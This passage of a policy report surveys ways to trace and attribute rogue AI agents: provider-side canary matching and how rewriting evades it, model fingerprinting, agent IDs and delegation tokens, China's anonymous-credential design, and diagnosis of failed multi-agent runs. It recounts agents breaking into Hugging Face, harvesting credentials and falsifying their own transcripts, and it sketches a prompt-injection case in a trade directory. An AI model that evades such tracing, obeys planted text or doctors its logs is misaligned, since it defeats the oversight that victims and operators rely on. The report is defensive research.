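or about 0.008 chance matches. In the first case the provider has to find the right session among some 47 candidates. In the second, a match is almost certainly the right one.

However, a threshold this close to k tolerates little loss, because the match fails once k − m + 1 of the planted properties are missing, which is two in both cases. If the provider requires only six of the nine, it can still find the session with three missing, but it should also expect about six chance matches.

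Real properties aren't independent. An angry caller is also more likely to write in short sentences and threaten to cancel. Classifiers also make mistakes and can detect a property that isn't there. In the hacking experiment described below, the detector reported an average of 6.3 out of 28 properties in sessions where nobody had planted any, or an average of 22.5% for each property. At that rate, about 1% of unmarked sessions would match four out of five properties if the properties were independent. Chocron and colleagues measured 3.6%.

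### What the experiments found

The researchers tested the protocol in three settings. For conversations, a small language model wrote 200,000 twelve-message exchanges on everyday topics, and about 180,000 of these served as the unmarked comparison. The planted properties came from a list of 30 writing habits, and a language model rewrote one of the user's messages for each property. For the web, the researchers planted canaries in pages from a 10,000-page sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, and compared them with around 200,000 untouched pages. The 28 web properties were mostly types of site, such as a charity or a hobby site.

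In the third setting, an agent built on Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, tried to hack into fifteen practice websites and retrieve a hidden flag from each. The researchers ran 300 sessions without canaries, using half to set the detector's thresholds and the other half to count false matches.

Lexical canaries worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't filtering anything. The search found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier in the practice sites' responses. On ordinary web pages, the result depended on how the agent prepared the page for its model. Simple extraction tools preserved nearly all of the eight best-performing of thirty types of visible canary. More were lost when a language model did the extraction, but each of the eight types still survived more than 60% of the time.

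The table gives the results for semantic canaries with five planted properties and no attempt at evasion.

| Setting | Properties required, out of 5 | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that matched | Unmarked sessions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Web | 4 | 96.9% | 10.6% | about 200,000 |
| Hacking | 4 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

The detection rates are high, but false matches are a serious problem at scale. With 100,000 active sessions, these rates would produce 1,500, 10,600 and 3,600 false matches respectively, along with one true match. Stricter settings reduce false matches considerably. When a match required at least six of nine planted properties, 0.20% of unmarked conversations matched, and when it required at least six of seven, 0.23% of unmarked web pages did. That would still leave roughly 200 false matches in 100,000 sessions,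 and at these settings the provider misses more than a fifth of the marked sessions.

Semantic canaries therefore produce a shortlist, as Chocron and colleagues also say. Suspending every account on it would mostly affect innocent customers. The provider could use other information to narrow the list, for instance by leaving out accounts that never use web tools. An authorised party that can reach the agent a second time could also plant a fresh selection and keep only the accounts that match both times. If false matches in the two rounds were independent, 200 wrong candidates would shrink to 0.4 (100,000 × 0.002²). In practice the list would shrink less, because an account whose ordinary traffic resembles the planted content will tend to match both times. The second round also makes it more likely that the provider misses the right session. If it finds that session 79% of the time, as it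 did with nine planted conversation properties and a threshold of six, it will find it in both rounds only about 62% of the time.

The detection rates may be somewhat too high. In the web and hacking settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the detector had more text in which to find properties, planted or not. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge this but did not compare examples of equal length. The hacking result for five properties comes from only 28 marked sessions, of which the detector found 27, and the researchers chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing how different settings performed.

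Two of the figures for conversations are inconsistent. According to the appendix, each property's detector misfires on 0.5% of unmarked conversations, so five detectors average 0.025 misfires per conversation. At most 0.83% of unmarked conversations (0.025 ÷ 3) could then have three or more misfires, however the errors cluster, but the reported rate is 1.5%. Presumably the two figures come from different detector settings, but this would need to be checked before anyone relies on the false-match rate. The experiments also used only data that were synthetic, public or from the researchers' own practice sites, and none from a commercial provider's logs, which contain a much wider range of sessions.

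### Why evasion has a price

An operator can defeat lexical canaries by rewriting all incoming text, without knowing which strings to look for. Semantic canaries are meant to make this harm the agent's performance. They are drawn from a list of properties that the agent needs for its work, so removing them also removes useful information. For example, a scam agent that can no longer tell an anxious victim from an angry one will be worse at manipulating either. Even an operator who knows the entire list doesn't know which properties were planted in a given case, and so has to interfere with many others as well.

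In the tests, general rephrasing did little to hide marked content. With five planted properties, it reduced the share that the provider found from 96.9% to 96.2% for web pages and from 96.4% to 92.9% for hacking sessions. The share for conversations fell more, to 83.1%. An adversary who knew the list of properties and targeted them hid much more. The provider still found 93.9% of the web pages, because a page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and body text, but it found only 71.4% of the hacking sessions and 19.2% of the conversations. Five semantic canaries therefore mostly fail against an informed scammer who talks to people one at a time.

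Planting more canaries improves the odds of a match. With nine in each conversation, the provider still found 84.7% of conversations after targeted rewriting, though only 47% if it required four matches. The rewritten messages were more than twice as long as the originals and had lost over a quarter of their names and numbers. That would surely hamper a scam that depends on account numbers and dates, but Chocron and colleagues did not test whether a scam would still have succeeded.

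In the hacking setting, targeted rewriting reduced the share of practice sites that the agent solved from 39% to 17% with six planted properties, and from 31% to 9% with seven. These numbers are noisy, however. With five properties, the share rose from 21% without interference to 25% after the rewriting that was supposed to handicap the agent. The rewriting plausibly reduces performance, but the samples are too small to establish by how much.

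An adversary could also discard any input that might contain canaries. To be safe at the strict settings, it would have to discard 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of web pages or 42.7% of hacking sessions. Whether this deters an adversary depends on what the agent is for. A scammer would lose most potential victims, but a spy who needs few resources for each attempt and can try again the next day might accept losing 43% of attempts.

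### What the protocol takes for granted

Matching works only if the provider still has the log. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider keeps full logs for a limited period, but they don't specify how long. The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the level of detail is up to the provider. A log that records when a session took place but not its text can't be used to find canaries. Some providers also offer business customers contracts under which they store no prompts or answers.

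There may be even less time for a semantic search. In the conversation tests, the detector used the model's activations, which a provider would keep only in a short-lived cache. If legal process takes three weeks, the cache will be gone. The provider could recompute the activations from stored text, which would take extra compute, or use a classifier that works directly on the text, as the researchers did in the other two settings. Both methods need the text, so the authorised party has to ask the provider to preserve its records as soon as the agent has read the canary, and settle the legal questions afterwards.

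The protocol also requires the provider to be honest and to keep each request secret from the operator. In most of the 2026 incidents, the provider was the operator. A request about an agent that had escaped from a developer's own test would go to the company under investigation, which would have to search its internal research systems as well as its customer logs. The method could still have saved time. When Hugging Face shut out its intruders on 13 July, it had records of what its servers had sent them, probably including strings that appeared nowhere else. It could have asked each large developer to search for a few of these strings. An honest search of OpenAI's test transcripts might then have produced a match a week before the two companies compared their findings. Nobody had set up a channel for such a request, and no rule would have obliged OpenAI to search.

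Usually the authorised party won't know which provider to ask, so it has to send the same request to every provider. The search will miss sessions at any provider that doesn't take part or is in a country that won't cooperate. Intermediaries add another step. A company that resells access to other companies' models knows who the customer is, but the company that runs the model may see only the reseller's account. And if an agent uses models from two providers, each provider's log may contain too few of the planted properties to reach the threshold.

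Other customers also have reason to worry about the search. The provider has to scan every session in the window, and with semantic canaries its staff may read a few hundred that are unrelated to the case. The search takes place inside the provider, though, and the authorised party sees nothing from unrelated sessions. The search resembles a reverse keyword warrant, which American police use to ask a search engine for everyone who looked up a certain term in a certain period. Civil-liberties groups object to those warrants because they begin with no suspect.

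Besides producing false matches, semantic searches can be abused. A provider that receives a list of properties can't tell whether anyone planted them. An authority could describe a dissident's concerns and writing style and call them canaries. Chocron and colleagues want providers to accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many they accept and keep records for audit. These safeguards work only if someone outside the requesting authority checks the basis. For example, the provider could demand a copy of the content the agent read, with proof of when it went online.

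Simultaneous investigations can also interfere with each other. With nine planted properties and a threshold of five, a conversation marked for one search matched a different search 1.9% of the time.

Finally, the protocol cannot trace an agent whose model runs entirely on machines the operator controls. If providers started tracing hosted agents reliably, criminals would have one more reason to run their own models.

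### Recognising the model from its behaviour

Other researchers try to identify the model behind an agent from the agent's behaviour. This needs no cooperation from a provider and works on self-hosted models. However, thousands of customers may use the same model, so this method can't identify the account. Investigators can use it to decide which provider to ask first, or to find signs that two attacks used the same setup.

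An agent's software leaves traces in the way it connects to a website, even before it does anything on a page. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded the timing of requests, the technical details of the encrypted connection, the headers that browsers send, and mouse and keyboard activity on their own website. A simple classifier distinguished six agent products from one another, from people and from conventional web crawlers without error. This was a small, controlled test, and the classifier was much less reliable after only three requests. It also identifies the product, such as ChatGPT's agent, rather than the model, which can change over time.

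In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify models from how they browse. A script recorded the clicks, scrolling and pauses of 14 models as they answered questions on Wikipedia and shopped on Amazon, and the classifier recognised the models with an F1 score of up to 96%. (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 100% is perfect.) All 14 models ran in the same harness, the software that turns a model's text into actions. On a different harness, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing. Training it on both harnesses raised the score to 74–81%. This range is more realistic for an investigation, because investigators rarely know an attacker's harness, but it still applies only if the classifier has been trained on that harness.

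Asking an agent questions is a better way to identify its model than watching what it does. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) describes a method that gives an agent multiple-choice questions disguised as the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. The questions have no right answer, but models have stable preferences. Asked twenty times to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red every time, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time. Ten questions were enough to identify 25 models with 99.0% accuracy. In a separate test with four widely used agents and seven models, thirty answers gave 99.7% accuracy.

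Pasquini and colleagues designed their method to identify agents used by attackers. They set up decoy services that offer something an intruder wants, such as login credentials, but first ask for the name of the model in use and a few written explanations. Many agents answer truthfully. With 15 candidate models, two of the decoys identified the right one in 90 to 92% of runs, mostly because the agents named it themselves. Writing style alone identified the model about half the time at best, compared with 7% for random guessing. Another decoy identified the harness, the software that runs the agent, in 92% of runs from signs such as how long it waited for a slow reply.

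In a smaller test with six models, agents were told to lie about which model they were. The name they declared was correct in only 8% of runs, but the model could still be identified from its writing style in 77%. This was easier than identifying an unknown attacker's model, because the researchers already had writing samples from all six models on the same decoy.

In one side experiment, they replaced the demand for a name with a hidden instruction to report it, and none of 30 runs revealed the agent's real model. In the runs they could assess, every agent recognised the instruction as a manipulation attempt during the attack, and several warned their operator that the server was probably a trap. A canary contains no instruction, so it is likely to attract less suspicion. Still, whoever plants one should expect the agent to be looking for traps, and an agent that finds one may leave before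 reading anything useful.

All these accuracy figures come from tests with a limited set of candidates. A classifier built to recognise 25 models may identify a 26th as whichever of them it most resembles. Some methods can reject unfamiliar models, but this is difficult. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, the model that was easiest to recognise when it was among the candidates was one of the hardest to flag as unknown when it was left out. Random variation in a model's output, the operator's instructions, input filters and updates to the model can also disturb these behavioural fingerprints, according to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026).

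Courts would need to be especially careful about what a fingerprint proves. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) distinguishes evidence for a family of models from evidence for one version or for one company's service, and warns that none of these establishes the others. An attack that looks like the work of a DeepSeek model could come from any company that hosts the model or from the attacker's own computer. It could also come from a different model, since the paper cites a method for training a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint.

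Attackers as well as victims can use these methods. Yan and colleagues, like Lugoloobi and colleagues, present their methods mainly as a threat to people who use agents, because a malicious website that recognises the model behind a visiting agent can choose the manipulation most likely to work on it.

Alternatively, an owner can mark an agent's behaviour in advance with a behavioural watermark. When the agent has several reasonable next steps, a secret key can bias the choice so that a long series of actions encodes an identifier. In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), each registered owner has such an identifier. A verifier can read it without access to the model, but needs the owner's log of how likely each action was. Every key holder must also be honest, because anyone with the key can produce evidence against any owner.

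This type of watermark suits owners who want to show, after an incident, which of the logged actions their agent took. *TRACE* (2026) lists this as one of its intended uses. The watermark does little against someone who wants to stay hidden. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) leaves attackers who adapt to the watermark as an open problem, and a scammer wouldn't register an identifier.

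## Can agents carry an identity that names the party behind them?

Canary tracing begins only once an agent has caused trouble. If the agents in the shop owner's log had presented a credential with every request, she could have seen at once which company was running them and asked it to stop. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent malfunctions and floods several websites with faulty requests. Each site reports the agent's ID to the company running the agent, which sees that all the complaints concern the same agent and shuts it down. Without an ID, each site could only block the agent from its own pages.

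A credential can include four kinds of evidence, and most proposals combine several of them.

| Layer | What it shows | Who or what vouches for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| System ID | The model or product, and its version | Developer or model provider | Which of many running copies acted |
| Instance ID | One running copy, roughly one session | Model provider or operator | Who gave it the task |
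| Delegation credential | Who authorised the agent, for what and until when | The person or firm, backed by an identity provider | Whether the agent did what that person wanted |
| Attestation | The program or machine that is running | A cryptographic proof or the hardware | Whether the program behaves well |

### What an agent ID contains

Chan and colleagues define an ID as an identifier with information attached. The identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The system part changes when the developer replaces the underlying model or a customer fine-tunes it. The instance part is needed because two copies of the same model can behave quite differently if their instructions differ or someone has hijacked one of them. The attached information could include a description of the system, a record of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started the instance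 or that it started.

Existing identifiers are less precise. A service can tell from an API key which customer is calling, but other services can't use that key to identify the same agent. A program can also send its name with each request, but any other program can send the same name.

A forger could alter a genuine ID on its way to the website, invent an ID in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption prevents alteration on the way. A digital signature prevents invented IDs, because only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, while anyone can check it. Preventing a forger from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent requires a further link between the ID and the particular message the agent sends. An ID that passes all these checks can still be wrong if the information behind it is out of date. As of April 2024, for example,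 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system.

The shop owner still can't tell from this who the agent is working for. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call the missing step identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to the agent. They compare it to car registration, where everyone can read the licence plate but the link to the driver is in a registry. The operators of an agent registry could likewise limit access to authorised parties.

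### Following one order

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed early design for this step. It builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. Suppose a customer wants her agent to buy a desk lamp from the shop for no more than €80.

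1. The customer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token with information about her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, and the agent gets a token of its own, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities. A company such as OpenAI could do this in the background when she creates the agent.
3. She signs a delegation token. It contains hashes of the other two tokens (short codes that no longer match if anyone alters the originals), the €80 limit, an expiry date and an address where the shop can check whether she has withdrawn her permission.
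4. The agent sends the tokens with its order. The shop checks the signatures, hashes and expiry date, asks whether the permission still stands, and compares the order with the limit. It would reject an order for €800.
5. The shop keeps a record of the tokens with the order. The delegation token can also include an address for logs, so that there is a record outside the shop.

If there is a dispute later, the shop has signed evidence of who authorised the agent and for what. A bank already knows its customer, because the law requires it to check, but it may not be able to tell her payments from her agent's. A delegation token lets the bank tell them apart and enforce a lower limit for the agent. The crude alternative is to give the agent a card number and tell it to stay within budget, but then nothing stops it from overspending if it misreads that instruction or follows a planted one.

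South and colleagues therefore want permissions in a fixed, machine-readable form that ordinary software can enforce. A language model could translate the customer's wishes into such rules for her to review. They concede that she may miss errors, and that people who face too many requests for approval start granting them without reading them. They leave for later work the question of how reliably a model would translate such wishes.

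The tokens prove that the customer allowed this agent to spend up to €80 at this shop, but not that she wanted what it bought. A hijacked agent could present the same valid tokens and order €80 worth of gift cards. The limit caps the damage, and the shop knows whose agent it was, but it can't tell from the tokens that someone else planted the instruction.

Identifying the responsible party gets more complicated when one agent passes work to another. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent restate its permissions in structured form, for the user or the first agent to approve and log. Chan and colleagues propose that every agent's ID link to the agent that started it. In their example, a scammer's agent starts several others, at different providers, to make phone calls. The phone company records each caller's ID, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its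 user. The police could probably also find the user through network addresses and court orders, and Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time. A user can break the link by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand.

### Proving which software is running

A valid signature proves that somebody used the right key, but not who used it or whether the agent's program is still the one its owner registered. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to prove both. It computes the agent's identifier from its program, so a different program would have a different identifier. The agent supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the registered program was the one that ran but doesn't reveal its code or private data. A biometric check controls who can activate the agent, and a blockchain holds the public record that links the agent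 to its owner. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that verification takes milliseconds.

SPIFFE, already an established standard, offers a simpler form of attestation. It gives each program in a company's data centres a cryptographic identity, and Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, recommend it for agents. But it identifies the machine or software container, and Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that this does not show which model parameters are running inside. Someone could register an agent with a well-behaved model and later swap in another.

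Ramil and colleagues would record a hash of the model and compare the agent's behaviour over time with what its registered model should do. The behaviour check is doubtful, because recognising a model from its behaviour can fail when only the harness changes. A legitimate software update could then look like a swapped model.

Attestation has two other limits. If the agent's program runs on the customer's laptop and calls a model on another company's servers, a proof about the program doesn't cover the model. Attestation also can't detect prompt injection, which hijacks an agent through the text it reads and leaves the code its owner registered unchanged.

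### Standards and adoption

The best-known agent protocols from 2024 and 2025 mainly help agents connect. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), from November 2024, is a standard way for agents to reach tools and data. In January 2025, South and colleagues found that it covered communication and optional access controls but not wider identity management. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from April 2025, each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and how other agents should authenticate. A year later, Kurtz and Krawiecka wrote that there is still no cryptographic way to verify who is accountable when agents delegate tasks through this protocol.

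The US standards agency, NIST, has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and in 2026 its cybersecurity centre began a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. Kurtz and Krawiecka take the project as a sign that authoritative American standards are coming. NIST's standards generally bind private companies only where a law or contract refers to them, so publishing one won't by itself make a shop check an agent's identity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists the development and standardisation of agent protocols among the key challenges.

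There is little evidence on adoption. Invited experts at the Institute for Security and Technology's workshop in late 2025 described provenance metadata and similar methods as unevenly adopted and too brittle for fast-moving actions. This was their impression, and nobody had measured it. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite figures of 80 or even 144 machine identities for every human one in large organisations, but these include service accounts, API tokens and automated workflows, so they don't show how many agents carry a credential that an unrelated shop could verify.

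Adoption may well be slow because, as Chan and colleagues noted in 2025, agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. While few agents carry IDs, shops have little reason to check for them, which in turn gives developers little reason to issue them. Encrypted web connections faced a similar problem, and became normal partly because browsers started warning people about sites that lacked them. A large payment company or online marketplace could put similar pressure on agent developers.

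### China's two-agency design

All of this seems to require users to give up their anonymity. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system meant to avoid this, which was due to open in the third quarter of 2026. A shop can verify that a real person or company is behind an agent without learning who. The paper's lead author heads a company that helped develop the system and owns a share in the business that operates it. The other authors work for state institutions, including two that run the system. The paper predates the launch and contains no data from actual use.

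In China, linking an agent to the person behind it requires information from two state bodies. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the person is, and the State Information Center, a public institution under the country's economic planning agency, knows which agent it is. Neither has the other's information, and only a shared reference number connects the two.

1. The user opens the Center's app, which sends her to the ministry's identity service. The ministry checks who she is, including by face scan. It tells the Center only that she is real and gives it a reference number, which no other organisation receives for her.
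2. She installs the Center's connector on her own machine and registers her agent's public key. The Center issues a credential confirming that a verified person stands behind the agent. It contains neither her name nor the number.
3. When the agent calls a service that demands accountability, it sends a fresh proof based on this credential. The service checks the proof and keeps it.
4. If the agent does harm, a legal authority orders the Center to hand over the reference number and then orders the ministry to turn the number into a name.

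For a company, a business registry takes the ministry's place in the first step.

Splitting the records has advantages over keeping a single database. A thief who copies one half gets a list of people or a list of agents, but can't match them. Shops and platforms have no names to sell or leak. But the victim can't look up who is responsible either, so the shop owner would have to persuade the authorities to start a trace.

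Nothing technical prevents a trace without due process. Both bodies belong to the same state, which can order them to cooperate. Each can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the two logs to review a complete trace. The system doesn't notify the person traced. The Center can also see that several agents belong to the same unnamed person, so disclosing that person's name once would link it to all of those agents' recorded activity.

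He and colleagues admit all this, and also that a cryptographic alternative, in which several parties share the ability to trace and a minimum number must cooperate to use it, would resist abuse better. They used the two-agency split because the ministry's existing service returned anonymous results, and they add that the state would probably appoint the parties in the cryptographic version too. They say such a system is defensible only where courts credibly constrain the authority that does the tracing, but decline to say whether China meets this condition. Most of the protection against the state depends on whether it does, so that protection can't be treated as established.

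The design also has a weakness that good courts wouldn't fix. Someone who wants to hide can pay, pressure or trick another person into passing the identity check. Even a working trace then leads to the wrong person, whom He and colleagues call a straw principal. They expect a black market in verified identities, as has happened under other real-name systems. Their system makes hiding this way fairly cheap, because someone who passes the check once can register any number of agents. Requiring a new check for each agent would make it more expensive, but honest users would have to repeat the check too.

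Its records also don't always identify the individual agent. Agents that share a connector with the agent that started them sign with the same key, so their signatures are indistinguishable. If the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board had shared a key in this way, a signed request would have identified the group but not the agent that sent it.

### Agents that show no ID

A rogue agent has no obvious reason to identify itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen logins and security flaws, and victims have no chance to ask this kind of intruder for an agent ID. IDs are more useful where an agent needs a service's cooperation, for instance to open an account, make a payment or place a phone call. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require IDs for the most consequential of these actions, such as large financial transactions, and that other services could slow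 down visitors without one. A rogue agent could still break into servers, but it would have more trouble paying for anything or contacting people.

In the RubyGems case, the agents uploaded their packages from newly created accounts. If the registry had required agents to show a verified ID when they signed up, a valid ID might have linked them to OpenAI in May instead of September. But OpenAI would probably not have issued IDs to agents it didn't expect to open accounts. The requirement could still have kept out agents without IDs, though RubyGems would not have learned whose they were.

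Either way, the registry would first have had to tell agents from people. Chan and colleagues suggest asking for an ID from any visitor who fails a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to detect bots, but they acknowledge that software increasingly passes such tests. An agent that can pass as a person doesn't need an agent ID. To close this gap, websites would have to ask human visitors to prove that they are human, which would restrict people's anonymity as well as agents'.

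The Chinese system has the same gap. The law did not require registration when He and colleagues wrote their paper, and services that don't require accountability can accept unregistered agents. The connector can stop an agent from bypassing the identity layer only if the agent's owner has installed it, though the paper states in one place that it ensures no agent can bypass the layer. If an agent does damage outside the calls that services check, investigators have to rely on ordinary evidence.

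IDs therefore help most when an honest customer's agent is misconfigured or hijacked, because honest customers have no reason to avoid using IDs. They help less against criminals, who can get someone else to be named as the responsible party, and hardly at all against an open-weight model that runs on a private machine and attacks systems only by exploiting their security flaws.

### Stolen and borrowed credentials

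Widespread IDs would also give agents and criminals something new to steal. OpenAI's agents collected login credentials wherever they found them, and a stolen agent credential can both give the thief access and direct suspicion at its owner. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users could face accusations they lack the expertise to refute, and argue that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

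Better design reduces the risk. A thief can do little with a delegation token that expires in an hour and covers one shop. If the agent must also sign each request with a secret key, as agents in the Chinese system can, a thief can't make a new request just by copying an old one. The owner can also have a stolen credential revoked, and a service that checks every call will then reject the next one. These measures help little if the thief controls the machine that stores the key, or if the owner hasn't yet noticed the theft. Lin and colleagues' biometric check makes it harder for a stranger to activate the agent, but an attacker who hijacks the agent through a planted instruction can wait until the owner has activated it.

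Lending is harder to prevent, because the owner cooperates. An owner can also keep the ID and pass on what it was used to buy, which Chan and colleagues compare to buying alcohol for minors. Owners may hesitate to lend the ID itself if any incidents stay on their own record. This deterrent is weaker in the Chinese system, where a platform that bans one agent can't recognise the next one from the same person. But the State Information Center can cut off all of a person's agents at once if an authorised government agency asks. This is what He and colleagues call a pseudonymous "kill switch". They don't specify which agencies may use it or how the person could appeal.

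### Anonymity and access

People have ordinary reasons not to want their name attached to everything an agent does for them, which might include booking medical appointments, comparing insurance and looking for a new job. South and colleagues acknowledge that the identity provider in their design could track a user's agents across services. Using a different pseudonym for each service would reduce this tracking, as would credentials that the user holds and can show without involving the provider each time. A user could then prove only what a shop needs to know, for example that a real person has authorised the purchase.

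Hiding the name isn't always enough to conceal who is behind an agent. Services that compare their records can combine everything one agent ID has done, and if the agent manages a single household's appointments, its bookings reveal which household it belongs to. Chan and colleagues also worry that companies will use such records to rank users and deny some of them service on the basis of misleading correlations, and that governments will force companies to reveal who is behind particular agents. Chocron and colleagues designed canary tracing partly to avoid these problems. It requires neither universal registration nor constant exposure of identity, but an investigator has to start from almost nothing each time.

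Because of these risks, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and they think services should remain open to agents without IDs. The shop owner, for example, could let any agent read her prices at a modest rate but require an agent placing a large order to show who authorised it. This rule would have limited the flood of requests in her log, but she still would not have known whose agent it was. A stricter rule would work better against rogue agents but exclude more legitimate ones.

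People who run their own agents are most at risk of exclusion because they have no provider to issue an ID. They would have to switch to a commercial service or go without an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automated issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections. This would give these people access, but it wouldn't identify who is responsible for an agent. Let's Encrypt confirms only that someone controls a web address, and a similar certificate for agents would prove only that someone controls a key. To name the person, someone still has to check an identity document or a face. As He and colleagues note, face recognition makes more errors for some demographic groups than for others, and a person who fails the ministry's scan can't register an agent.

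## Can investigators tell which agent, instruction or party caused the damage?

An agent ID or a session log can identify the right company without showing what went wrong. Suppose a wholesaler supplies flour to several hundred bakeries. An employee tells the company's agent to "tidy up the customer list and close dead accounts". The agent starts a sub-agent to find out which bakeries have gone out of business. The sub-agent reads a trade directory where someone has hidden an instruction for AI systems to report every bakery on the page as closed, so it reports 60 bakeries as closed. The first agent closes their accounts, and the ordering system cancels their deliveries without anyone's approval, leaving them with no flour on Monday.

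Everyone agrees whose agent it was, but there are at least five candidates for the cause.

| Possible cause | What would have prevented the damage | What a log must contain to show it |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's instruction | A definition of "dead", such as no orders for a year | The exact words, and who gave them |
| The planted line | An honest page | A copy of the page as the sub-agent received it |
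| The sub-agent | Treating the line as text on a page, not as an order | Its full input and its report |
| The first agent | Comparing the report with last week's orders | The report it received and the records it looked up |
| The ordering system | Human approval for closing many accounts at once | The permissions and approval rules in force that day |

The model's developer is involved too, since a model with better training against planted instructions might have ignored the line.

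Researchers who study failed agent runs use different rules to choose among such causes. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call an agent's mistake decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest. In the flour case, that is probably the sub-agent's false report. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point when failure became inevitable. If a later agent was responsible for checking and could still have fixed the problem, they attribute the failure to the missed check. In the flour case, the cause would then be the first agent, if checking was part of its job. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) also rejects automatically choosing the earliest mistake, because an early mistake may have had no bearing on the failure.

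With both rules, investigators can choose only among steps that the agents took, so they can't identify the employee, the attacker or the missing approval rule as the cause. This is enough for a developer who wants to know which agent to repair, but not for the bakeries, which want to know who should pay.

### What the log has to record

An execution-chain log covers everything that happened between the instruction and the damage. Chen and colleagues describe a log format that includes the task, the system's design, and each agent's instructions and tools. For each step, it also includes the step number, the agent's name, everything the agent received and produced, and the details of any tool it used, including whether the tool worked. The researchers collected this with a program that sits between the agents and the model and copies every request and answer, so they didn't have to change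 the agents.

Many logs contain only agents' outputs. In the flour case, such a log would show the sub-agent reporting 60 closures but not the hidden line, so the sub-agent would seem to have made them up. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably identify the cause from outputs alone in at least 21% of the failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected. In tests by Chen and colleagues, an AI investigator found the right step in 30% of cases with the full log, and in 17% without the inputs and the description of the system.

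Their format is meant for developers debugging their own software. For a dispute with outsiders, the log also needs a link from each agent to the one that started it, and a copy of the web page, because the attacker can delete the hidden line the next day. The log should be kept somewhere the agents can't write, since OpenAI's agents falsified entries in their own transcripts during the Hugging Face incident. It will hold a lot of customer data, which is a reason to limit who can read it and how long the company keeps it.

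If the sub-agent belongs to another company, the wholesaler's log will contain only the question sent and the answer received. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes three kinds of system: those that one organisation governs, those that several organisations run under shared rules, and those in which agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The wholesaler can require complete logs in the first case and negotiate for them in the second, but in the third it may not know whom to ask.

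### How often automated diagnosis is right

Reading these logs is slow. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on questions that required web searches or files. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent responsible and the decisive step in each run, and they were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels.

The researchers then gave the logs to language models. GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, compared with about 21% for random guessing. It was much worse at finding the decisive step. Its best result was 14.2%, when it read the log one step at a time, compared with about 12% for guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the decisive step. It did better at finding patterns across many runs, and in one system it correctly identified the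 agent that was most often at fault.

Results have improved since then. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps. It also introduced a method that searches for suspicious steps, then checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small statistical model to recognise faulty steps from patterns of words and characters. The table gives the best results in these studies for failures that arose naturally.

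| Benchmark | Failed runs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant (from Chen and colleagues), with the correct answer known and re-runs allowed | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| CatchBench, using 126 of the Who&When failures | 126 | not reported | 37.5% |

Always naming the role most often at fault in each group of runs would have been right 40.3% of the time, so 51.1% is an improvement of only 10.8 percentage points.

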